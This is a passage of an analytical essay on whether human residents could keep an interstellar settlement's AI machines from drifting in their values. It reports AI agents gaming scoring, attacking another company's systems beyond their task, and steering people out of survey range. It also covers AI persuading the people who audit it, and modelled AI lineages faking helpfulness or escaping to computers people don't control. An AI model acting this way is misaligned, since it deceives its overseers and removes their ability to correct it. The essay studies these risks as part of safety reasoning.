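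However, Aouad and colleagues assume that people compare options before anyone knows which ones will matter. The habitat's residents could instead look at the plan the machines had actually chosen and reject the sedatives, and the machines would then learn exactly where the score is wrong. This is an advantage of having people there, but it may also turn into a long contest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a cycle in which an AI system exploits the evaluator's mistakes, someone repairs the evaluator, and the system adapts to the repair as optimization continues. If the residents ban sedatives, the machines might start moving mourners to quiet rooms where nobody surveys their mood.

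Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable AI system with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The proof assumes a fixed goal, so people might avoid this outcome by repeatedly revising the welfare score, but only if they could revise it as fast as the machines found new faults in it.

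A recent case suggests how strongly a score can shape what AI agents do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examines an incident in July 2026 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. METR found that hundreds of agents taking a test had become preoccupied with how an automated program would score them. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They went on to attack another company's systems, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scoring worked. Some joined in after recognising that the attack was outside their task, so they did not lack information about what people wanted.

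### Which failures people would catch

Residents would often find goal drift hard to see. Suppose the founders told the machines to save 20% of output for building a second settlement, and over 200 years the share falls to 2%. In the first year it drops only to about 19.8%. Anyone who compared the accounts over two centuries would easily understand the change, but few people would have a reason to look. Those who did might approve, since the machines had spent the difference on their homes. Residents would object sooner if the machines diverted food or power away from them, so they would be least likely to correct drift from the founders' goals when it made them more comfortable.

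Residents are much better placed to notice optimization excess, because the welfare score is supposed to measure their own lives. A widow who wants to grieve without sedatives can object without knowing how the machines calculate the score, and her objection is evidence that the score has left something out. But complaints lower the score, so the machines in this habitat score higher whenever someone decides not to complain. Residents would also fail to notice some of their losses. If the machines steered children away from difficult friendships because quarrels disturb sleep, those children might grow up without knowing what they had missed.

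If the machines stopped giving any weight to embodied concerns, such as pain, their behaviour might not change for a long time. A hospital, for example, would keep using anaesthetics because its written procedures required them. The change could first become apparent in an emergency that the procedures didn't cover, such as a fire in which the machines saved the computers before the patients. Everyone present would condemn this at once, but too late to save the patients. Smaller failures would give earlier warning, because people who are hurt or hungry usually notice. But people who have never gone hungry might pay less attention if the machines let the food reserves run down.

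Humans therefore seem best able to notice excessive optimization when it makes their daily lives worse. They could easily judge a loss of embodied concerns but might notice it too late, and they would probably miss most goal drift that did not harm them.

### Speed, difficulty and deference

Suppose the settlement's machines make a million decisions a day and each of the 3,000 residents reviews ten of them, so that 3% are reviewed. If the machines make the same mistake once in every 10,000 decisions, a random sample of that size will contain about three examples a day, so people could discover a common fault without reviewing everything. But a single disastrous decision has a 97% chance of not being reviewed, unless someone knows beforehand that it deserves attention.

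People can also fall behind when they investigate something they already know about. METR's three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and had more than a thousand extremely long records of agents' actions and reasoning. According to METR, they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Settlers who did the same would still be judging the machines, but mostly from summaries that other machines had written.

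Even experts with enough time can accept a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

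| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures don't show how often doctors make mistakes with real products. But ten good suggestions were enough to make most of the doctors doubt what they saw, and settlers might have received good advice all their lives.

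Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. People could therefore become a worse check on machines as the machines improve.

Deference of this kind can be reasonable. Suppose the machines make one wrong decision in 10,000, and a reviewer objects to 80% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the right ones. In 10,000 decisions she raises about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.8 justified objections. Over 99% of her objections are wrong, so she and her colleagues learn to ignore her doubts. Mistaken objections can also do great harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an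 Iranian airliner in 1988 after their combat system correctly identified it as civilian and they rejected the identification.

Training in how AI works may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received correct suggestions, and others received suggestions with deliberate, serious errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower.

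Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify military targets, gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. Automation bias was less common among the cadets than among 702 members of the public in nine countries who took the same test. The cadets had studied military technology and AI, but the comparison can't show that this training made the difference, because the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets had volunteered for the survey, and the public had answered in an earlier study.

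Whether people correct a machine also depends on the effort and difficulty involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations from the system don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. People in a settlement would probably check an AI system's work on the reactor less carefully than its work on simpler tasks, such as planning meals.

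People also struggle to tell when advice has made their judgment worse. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students before and after they used AI. Diagnoses became more accurate for 65 students and less accurate for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they seemed to know that it had changed their minds but not whether it had helped.

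Some evidence points away from deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes in a real-world trial and found no detectable sign that doctors helped by a chatbot had simply adopted its assessments. This can't show whether they would have caught a rare error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned towards their old habits.

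Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half also saw the system's general accuracy and a traffic light showing how reliable its advice was likely to be in each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But three other language models produced the traffic lights, so the physicians were partly relying on those models to judge when to distrust ChatGPT.

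### When the machines change the people who judge them

Everything so far depends on people's standards staying the same while they check. Machines could weaken the check by changing those standards, and they seem to be good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the studies of political attitudes, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The table gives the average change, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral.

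| Persuader | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and had chosen the issues and prepared for them. In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

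The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote almost 300 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This is a serious weakness if people are supposed to judge machines. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that AI systems with bad aims could persuade the people who audit them.

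These effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Opinions on a policy are also easier to change than deeper values. But the participants were paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for about 15 minutes, whereas settlers might talk to the same machines every day from early childhood.

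Machines can change people's judgement without trying to persuade anyone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether each group was, on average, more happy or more sad. Half of the groups were sadder, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers amplified this bias, answering "more sad" 65% of the time.

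New participants then did the task and saw the AI's answer after giving each of their own. They had answered "more sad" 50% of the time before this. By the last round, 61% of their first answers were "more sad", even though they gave each one before seeing the AI's. Within 300 trials, they had moved about three quarters of the way to the AI's bias. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias didn't grow. It grew somewhat when the researchers presented the AI as a human, but less than when participants knew it was an AI. Across their experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot found that participants often didn't realize how much the AI had influenced them.

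Judging faces is very different from moral judgement, but some evidence is more directly relevant. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that flattering answers from AI can make people less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel or to make peace. The flattery also increased their trust in the AI, so the people most affected might be the least likely to object.

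*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI system's actions change the preferences and values by which people will later judge it. In the habitat, the machines could do this by raising children to want very little. As adults, these people would sleep well, truthfully report good moods and have no complaints. If asked whether the machines had treated them well, they would say yes.

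A simple model shows what this does to a reference. Suppose the machines' values move steadily away from the founders' at v units a year, and each year people absorb a fraction c of the gap between their own values and the machines'. After t years the gap is

g = (v / c)(1 − e^(−ct))

Suppose machines' values drift 1 unit per century, and people object once the gap between their own values and the machines' reaches 1 unit. If people's values stay fixed, they object after 100 years. If people's values shift toward the machines' by 0.5% of the gap each year, they object after about 139 years. At 5% a year, the gap levels off at 0.2 units and they never object. In that case, after a thousand years the machines have moved 10 units from the founders' values and the people have moved 9.8.

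In that last case, anyone who measured only the distance between the machines' values and those of the living would conclude that the settlement was doing very well. But the residents' approval would be very weak evidence that the machines had not drifted, because the machines had produced most of that approval.

Machine influence can also be good. Glickman and Sharot found that people's judgements improved when they worked with an accurate AI. Settlers who learned from machines that a food was poisonous, or that a despised group was harmless, would have better reasons for their views than before. Cutting off all influence would therefore block some considered change as well as drift.

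### Keeping people's judgement independent

One precaution is to ask people what they think before they hear from the machines. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who found that people relied less on AI recommendations when they had to decide first. But they also liked and trusted the system less than versions without that requirement. Settlers might vote to drop the rule as a nuisance long before they needed it. The rule would also do little about influence that had built up over years, since participants in the faces experiment gave their own answers first and still absorbed the bias.

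Limits on the media would reduce the pressure. If the machines had to write at human length and speed, they would lose the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured but still be about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater. Labels seem to achieve even less, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that telling readers a message came from AI has not reduced its effect. A settlement could go further and reserve its newspapers and political debates for people, but that would work only if those people didn't get their facts and arguments from machines.

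Separate schooling offers stronger protection but has greater drawbacks. The settlement could choose some children by lot and have people teach them from books written before the landing. Once they were adults, a difference between their views and everyone else's would be evidence of the machines' influence. But if 300 of 3,000 adults had been taught separately, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 6 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly, so the comparison would detect only large effects. It also wouldn't show which group was right, because the others might have learned something true from the machines. Parents might also reasonably object to giving a tenth of the settlement's children a worse education for an experiment.

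Deliberation among people could help with the last problem. A jury drawn from both groups could meet without machines, hear each side's reasons and decide which changes to accept. The faces experiment modestly supports this, since people who saw only other people's answers didn't become more biased. But that experiment involved no discussion, and a jury can share the prejudices of the wider community.

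The settlement would also need to test its reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that human overseers of AI practise on cases known to be wrong and not be penalised in their careers for overruling a system. The settlement could slip a hundred faulty plans into each year's reviews and count how many the reviewers caught. It could also have each generation judge the same set of old cases, such as whether to sedate a widow who wants to grieve. If the verdicts changed over time, people would at least know that their standards had changed and could ask why.

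These precautions conflict when the machines' work is difficult. A jury with little exposure to machines could visit a hospital ward and judge soundly how the ward treated the dying. But it could not judge the design of a reactor without help from engineers, who would have spent their working lives learning from the machines.

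## Why presence without power may not be enough

Even if a jury judged soundly, the machines could ignore it. Suppose the habitat's residents decide that dying patients should have family visits again, but the hospital's scheduling system still doesn't schedule them. If the residents merely live there, they can only complain again. If they own the computers, or if their votes bind the machines, they can replace the system. If the machines depend on their work, for instance because only people can restart the reactor after a fault, they can refuse to do it until the visits resume.

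Having a say and being needed don't always go together. Enslaved people did most of the work on a plantation but had no say in running it, while pensioners in a democracy do little paid work but have as many votes as anyone else. A veto also needs someone to enforce it, and residents may be unable to do so if machines count the votes, guard the reactor and draft every alternative plan.

In the anchor model, the gap between human and machine values depends heavily on how much influence people keep. If people's values drifted as fast as the machines' and people lost nine tenths of their influence, the typical gap after 100 centuries would be 9.3 units instead of 3.2. That is not far below the 14.1 units for machines with no human influence.

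### Systems that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they couldn't work without them. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but also just by taking part. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee because customers have money to buy it, and most customers earn that money by doing work somebody needs. If machines did the work, less of the money would go to people, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

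States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a loyal army has a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such governments with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Even a dictator needs guards, and human guards can refuse to shoot, while machine guards might never do so.

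Cultures have needed people to carry them, so a creed that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them. This limited how harmful ideas could become. The limit would no longer hold if machines passed ideas to one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. Even models from other companies can fall into the same character after a few lines of prompting.

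People might lose influence without becoming poorer. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. In the worse outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to restrain another, the obvious safeguard, only moves the problem. If a state taxed the owners of machines and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. They add that influence between systems can also work against people, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their wealth to shape laws and attitudes.

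History gives the argument mixed support. Plantation owners badly needed their workers and still treated them terribly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that systems which relied on people have produced abhorrent results, and claim only that this reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. That is not much protection. But rich countries spend heavily on people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, and Norway stayed democratic after it grew rich on oil. A defender could reply that most voters expect to grow old, and that Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run the country. No society has ever been able to do without all of its people, so the argument has not been clearly tested.

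Kulveit and colleagues think competition causes much of the harm on Earth, because firms and states that keep people in charge lose to those that don't. A settlement that needed no human labour would have an advantage here if it had a single government and was light years from any rival, because it could keep people in charge at little risk. But people on Earth could use their remaining bargaining power to win lasting rights before machines replaced them, and settlers would arrive with no bargaining power. If all 3,000 went on strike, the reactors, farms and factories would keep running, and the strikers would still need the machines for air.

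Any power the settlers had would come from the founders' charter and from machines that obeyed it. The case for a human presence is therefore partly circular, because people would keep the machines faithful only if the machines were already faithful enough to obey them.

### Help as insurance

Founders could try to avoid this circle by building machines that need people, but dependence may not be enough to protect people. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly, since they would depend on people as people depend on animals. But people also depend on the hens they keep in poor conditions on battery farms. Lo and Zhao, who quote Butler, built their model to find out when dependence would be enough.

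The model follows lineages of AI systems. A lineage is a group of copies that share weights (the numbers learned in training) and equipment, so a single fault can affect them all. In each cycle of training and deployment, copies earn resources and use them to make more copies. Helpful copies spend a fraction c of those resources on a service to people, such as public health. Self-directed copies spend everything on multiplying, so they multiply faster in ordinary cycles.

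Each cycle has probability p of a failure that hits the whole lineage, after which people restore some of the copies. Targeting accuracy, s, is the chance that people restore a copy that has helped them rather than a self-directed one, so at s = 0.5 their choice is no better than chance. Self-repair, h_A, is the number of copies that each existing copy can carry through a failure without people, and h_H is the number that human restoration adds. Helping people is therefore a small disadvantage in every ordinary cycle and a large advantage after a disaster.

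Because growth compounds, a lineage that loses nearly everything once may never catch up. Selection favours the share of helpful copies, f, that gives the highest average logarithm of growth:

p log(h_A + h_H(1 − s + rf)) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

Here r = 2s − 1, and m is the number of copies that a self-directed copy makes in an ordinary cycle. The best share is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

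or zero if this comes out negative, and one if it comes out above one. The value of the insurance is p/c. People's mistakes reduce it, because self-directed copies then get the benefit without paying. Self-repair reduces it too, because a lineage that can rescue itself needs less insurance.

If failures strike in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, the helpful share is 20% when people target perfectly and copies cannot repair themselves. The share drops to about 15% at 95% accuracy and reaches zero at about 85.5%, the targeting threshold. Even with perfect targeting, it falls to zero at the autonomy threshold, where self-repair reaches about 20% of what people can do.

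In the model, machines have no incentive to help people who treat all machines alike. If the residents kept every machine's power supply running, the machines would depend on them completely, but the helpful ones would gain no advantage over the rest.

An interstellar settlement would probably start beyond the autonomy threshold. Spare parts from Earth would take decades to arrive, so the founders would want machines that could recover from almost any fault by themselves. The founders could leave one repair to people, such as turning a physical key to restart the main computers. But if the people with the keys fell ill or quarrelled, a brief fault could become a disaster for everybody.

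Residents might do better to reward helpful machines in ordinary times, for example with extra computing power. In the model, every copy helps once the reward, B, satisfies rB ≥ c. If accuracy (r) is 95% and helping takes 10% of a copy's normal output (c), a reward worth about 11% of that output is enough, however rare failures are. This is the model's most hopeful result for a settlement, but it requires residents to control something the machines can't get elsewhere.

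Selection could favour some help, but too little to keep people from dying out. Suppose each self-directed copy harms people as much as each helpful copy benefits them. Once machines vastly outnumber people, the human population can survive only if more than half of the copies help. In the example, insurance alone led only 20% to help.

### How machines could stop needing people

A lineage could spend resources on repairing itself instead of helping people. At 95% accuracy and a cost of 10%, if each restoration adds one copy, a unit of resources spent on helping people yields nine units of restoration. If a unit spent on self-repair yields more than nine, selection favours self-repair alone. The helpful share then drops to zero, although the lineage still spends about as much on insurance as before.

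Growth can have the same effect if people can restore only a fixed number of machines. Suppose a million machines can each do 2% as much to repair themselves as people can do for them. If their number grows to ten million, people can do only a tenth as much for each one, so self-repair rises to 20% of human help. With perfect targeting and the same figures for failures and cost, the helpful share reaches zero at about 10.2 million machines, even though neither the technology nor the residents' conduct has changed.

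Copies of one model might also all act alike, but Lo and Zhao's main model assumes they act independently. A lineage that acts as one can't insure itself by having a fifth of its copies help, so it must help fully or not at all. Lo and Zhao show that this makes help harder to sustain. In the example with perfect targeting, full help survives only if self-repair is below about 0.6% of human capacity, compared with 20% when copies act independently.

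Targeting also takes effort. When a resident spends her evenings checking which machines deserve repairs, all her neighbours benefit, including those who never check. If everyone shares the benefit equally, selection among people eliminates the checkers. If checkers keep part of the benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Suppose checkers never make mistakes, everyone else restores machines at random and the machines cannot repair themselves. With the same figures as before, the machines would have no reason to help until checkers made up more than 71% of the population, or about 2,130 of the 3,000 residents.

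A real settlement could pay a few inspectors to decide which machines to restore. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out such institutions. Inspectors would solve most of the free-rider problem, but the residents would have to keep paying them through long periods when nothing went wrong.

### Penalties and decoupling

At present people have more direct power, because they decide which AI systems to copy. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that removes a fraction of the new copies of any system people judge to be self-directed. In their example, people misjudge 10% of helpful systems and 10% of self-directed ones. Really helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%, and escaping to computers that people don't control reduces it by 20%. Faking and escaping both avoid the penalty entirely. The table shows growth relative to a self-directed system without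 any penalty.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Really helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real help does best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty doesn't outweigh the disadvantage of helping, and a stronger one harms misjudged helpful systems so much that faking does better.

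The range of penalties that favour real help depends strongly on how well people judge. If they misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, any penalty above about 11%, however harsh, would favour real help. But if the burden of faking were only 11% and people still misjudged 10%, no penalty would work. A 10% error rate may be optimistic for machines whose work residents hardly understand.

To impose a penalty, people must also be able to manage without the machines they punish. Lo and Zhao suppose that this independence reduces people's growth by 30% but saves them when AI fails. If the chance of failure is 1% per AI cycle and a human generation contains 50 cycles, selection favours full independence. If the chance is 0.2%, selection favours independence in only about 32% of cases. In their example, that share must reach 40% for people to impose a penalty strong enough to favour help. People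 would therefore be less able to control more reliable machines. Independence could reduce growth far more in a sealed habitat, where residents would need air and food that didn't depend on AI.

Penalties end at decoupling, when people stop deciding which systems get copied. Suppose helping reduces a system's growth by 5%, failures are rare and people restore machines at random. The ratio of helpful to self-directed systems then falls by 5% each cycle. After 50 cycles, or one human generation, it is about 7.7% of its starting value (0.95^50). If 99% of systems were helpful at decoupling, about 88% would be helpful after one generation, 37% after two and 4% after three.

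Help fades more slowly if people keep favouring helpful machines when they restore them. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. The average share of helpful machines was still at least 87% during the first human generation, but it eventually settled at 48%, 38% and 20%. It typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach those levels. Residents could spend their whole lives among mostly helpful machines without realising that selection was already working against help.

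### How often people prevail in the model

In another set of simulations, people could restore more machines as their own numbers grew. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 histories that began identically and differed only in when failures struck. People prevailed within ten human generations in 52% of them, meaning the helpful share rose above the 32% that people needed for long-term growth. To reach that level, people had to be able to restore nearly six times as many copies as the machines could restore on their own.

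Early luck could determine the outcome. In one history, five failures in the first human generation held the machines back long enough for people to multiply and make help worthwhile. In another, only one failure occurred, the machines multiplied too fast, and the human population declined towards zero.

In Lo and Zhao's model, machines never wipe people out if they can't repair themselves at all. When the human population shrinks, people restore fewer machines, so the next failures leave fewer machines and the human population recovers. But Lo and Zhao assume that people do well without AI. In a settlement where machines ran the air supply, a failure big enough to stop them would probably kill the residents first.

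The 52% depends on the simulation's parameters. Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of parameters without self-repair or rewards, and selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them. With a reward of 20%, the figure was 36.4%. When they assumed more frequent failures, less burdensome help, better targeting and a lower need for help all at once, it was 99.7%. They warn that these figures are not probabilities, since nobody knows realistic values for the parameters.

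They also list other limits. They simply assume how AI affects human population growth, and they mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever selection favours. AI systems in the model can't plan ahead or influence the institutions that judge them. The thresholds are therefore much more useful for showing which conditions matter than for predicting what a settlement would do.

The model also covers only behaviour, so a machine counts as aligned whenever it provides the service, even if its goals have drifted and it would stop as soon as people stopped restoring it. What counts as a service depends on what the people now alive choose to reward. In the settlement where everyone wants edited children, selection would favour machines that provide them, so this kind of dependence would do little to preserve the founders' values.

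### How many people would be enough

The number of people a settlement would need depends on how the machines acquire their aims. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) models a population whose members repeatedly copy the opinion of a randomly chosen member, except for a few zealots who never change their minds. If equal numbers of zealots support two opinions, the population stays close to an even split. Its typical distance from that split shrinks in proportion to 1/√Z, where Z is the number of zealots on each side, and hardly depends on the size of the population. With 50 zealots on each side, support for either opinion usually stays within about five percentage points of half, whether the population is ten thousand or ten million.

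If the zealots are split unequally, average opinion matches the balance among them, and if they all agree, everyone else eventually adopts their view. A few residents who never change their views could therefore keep the values of millions of machines from drifting, provided the machines copied them.

They would need a long time, though. In the equations of Mobilia and colleagues, the gap closes at a rate equal to the zealots' share of the population. Ten unbending people among a million machines would need about 69,000 rounds of copying to close half of it, or 190 years if everyone copied someone once a day. The pattern of contacts matters too. *Does a Single Zealot Affect an Infinite Group of Voters?* finds that one zealot eventually wins over an infinite population arranged along a line or on a flat grid, but not in three or more dimensions.

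Lo and Zhao's result about growing machine numbers seems to contradict this, because there the outcome depends on how much help people can give each machine. The difference is in what people supply. A million machines can copy one person's opinion without any extra effort from that person, but time spent repairing one machine can't be used to repair another. Some repairs can be copied too. A software patch, for example, can fix every copy at once, and Lo and Zhao assume that growing machine numbers don't dilute this kind of help.

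A machine settlement would break most of the voter model's assumptions. The model's population is fixed, but machines multiply, and a million new copies of a machine would start with that machine's aims, not a resident's. Every member of the model is equally persuasive, whereas machines seem better than people at changing minds. Residents also change their own views over time, so the opinion that kept the machines from drifting would itself change.

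Some machines might never change their goals either. If ten residents held permanently to one goal and 990 machines to another, only about 1% of the population would side with the residents on average, no matter how many other machines there were.

Machines could also stop consulting people. In *Role of Zealots on the Adaptive Voter Model*, Cheung, Liu and Szeto (2021) let members of a population change whom they are connected to. They found that the outcome then depends on how readily members form links as well as on the number of zealots. When zealots were scarce, the time the population took to settle grew exponentially with its size.

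In other situations, a small group has little effect until it reaches a critical size. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of opinion models, describes a case in which a population with few zealots can settle near either of two opinions. Once the share of zealots passes a critical level, most people support the opinion with more zealots.

Researchers have found thresholds in experiments on naming conventions too. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which groups of people agreed on a name for something before bots joined them and kept using a different one. The bots made up between 15% and 35% of each group, and a model fitted to the experiment gave a critical share of about 25%. Estimates from other studies of social change range from 3.5% to 40%.

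*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) tested the same idea with populations of language models. The critical share ranged from 2% with one model to 67% with another, depending partly on which name the models already preferred. One population abandoned the weaker name without any committed members.

With a million machines, 3,000 residents would make up only 0.3% of the settlement's population. They would fall short of all these thresholds unless the machines already tended toward what the residents favored. Names are arbitrary, so these experiments can't show how many people it would take to change a machine's aims, but they suggest that copying among machines is far from neutral.

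### The cost of keeping people

People need air, food, living space and about twenty years to grow up, so a settlement that had to include them would probably found new settlements more slowly than one run only by machines. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that values which favour expansion should become more common among civilisations that spread through space, because those who hold them gain more territory. The same selection can happen within a civilisation, as the groups keenest to expand gain most of its resources. The essay quotes Hanson's 1998 argument that, far from home and without property rights in unclaimed places, the leading colonists would come to value whatever kept them in the lead.

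The effect could be large. Suppose stars are ten light years apart and ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes a century. Suppose also that settlements with people wait 400 years before sending the next ship, while those without people wait 20. The frontier of the settlements without people then moves about four times as fast and, if nothing blocks it, encloses about 72 times as much space in the same time.

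Readers of the essay gave reasons to expect weaker selection. One argued that selection requires many different groups to compete for a long time. Another pointed out that if ships travelled at nearly the speed of light, even slightly expansionist civilisations would spread about as fast as the most expansionist ones. This weakens selection most when trips are long. If each ship flew a thousand light years at nearly the speed of light and the waiting times stayed the same, the settlements without people would enclose only about 2.6 times as much space as those with people.

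The essay also discusses an argument by Carl Shulman that those who want many people to lead rich, happy lives have nearly as much reason to expand as those who value expansion for its own sake. They could claim territory first and pursue their other aims later. Founders might send machines ahead to claim the stars and send people afterwards. But the machines would spend centuries without people, and their aims might have drifted by the time anyone arrived to check them.

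An unchangeable charter could require every settlement to include people. If all the settlements obeyed it, selection among them would have much less effect, but they would be locked into the rule even if it was a mistake. They could still lose territory to other civilisations, though according to the essay, that kind of selection would probably matter much less than selection within a civilisation that hasn't locked in its values.

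Founders who cared only about their own settlement could accept slow expansion. Faster neighbours would become a problem mainly if they wanted the same resources. But competition could also arise within the settlement. A habitat that closed its farms and nurseries could use the space and energy to build more machines, and it would outgrow the other habitats unless the residents had the power to stop it.

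## Whether machines could do the same work

If a settlement could keep its machines' values steady without people, it would save the resources needed for farms and nurseries. The case for a human presence therefore also depends on its fourth premise, that nothing using fewer resources would do the same job. Founders could seal off the part of each machine that holds its values, keep spare copies, restore old versions, consult simulated people, have machines check other machines, or send a library of human judgements. They would probably combine several of these, because each deals with a different cause of drift.

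### Protected values and spare copies

Hanson suggested on Overcoming Bias that an AI system's values could be sealed off from what it learns. A farm controller built this way could learn about soil and blight for centuries without changing the file that specifies whom the food is for. Hanson accepts that sealing off values would not stop competition or random shifts in influence.

Competition alone could transform a settlement even if every machine's values were perfectly protected. If one kind of controller starts as 1% of the total and multiplies 1% a year faster than the rest, it makes up half the total after about 460 years and 99.5% after a thousand. The settlement could prevent this by fixing each kind's share of the computers, but some authority would have to enforce the limit. Hanson thinks AI might make a strong enough government possible on Earth, and this might be easier in a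 single settlement, where there would be far less to govern.

Engineers may also find that an AI system has no separate part that holds its values and could be sealed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for digital stability in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Finnveden and his coauthors point out that humans, the only general intelligence so far, seem to spread their values across many intuitions and habits of thought. If AI systems do the same, learning about soil could also change what a controller cares about.

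Spare copies deal with a simpler problem, the accidental corruption of stored data. Suppose the settlement keeps three copies of a value file, and each has a 0.01 chance of corruption in any period. At the end of the period the machines compare the copies and overwrite any that disagrees with the other two. This fails only if at least two copies go wrong together, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

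That is about 34 times better than a single copy. But if a period is a year, three copies are not enough for ten thousand years.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority in one period | Chance of at least one in 10,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.0003 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 9% |
| 7 | 0.0000003 | 0.3% |

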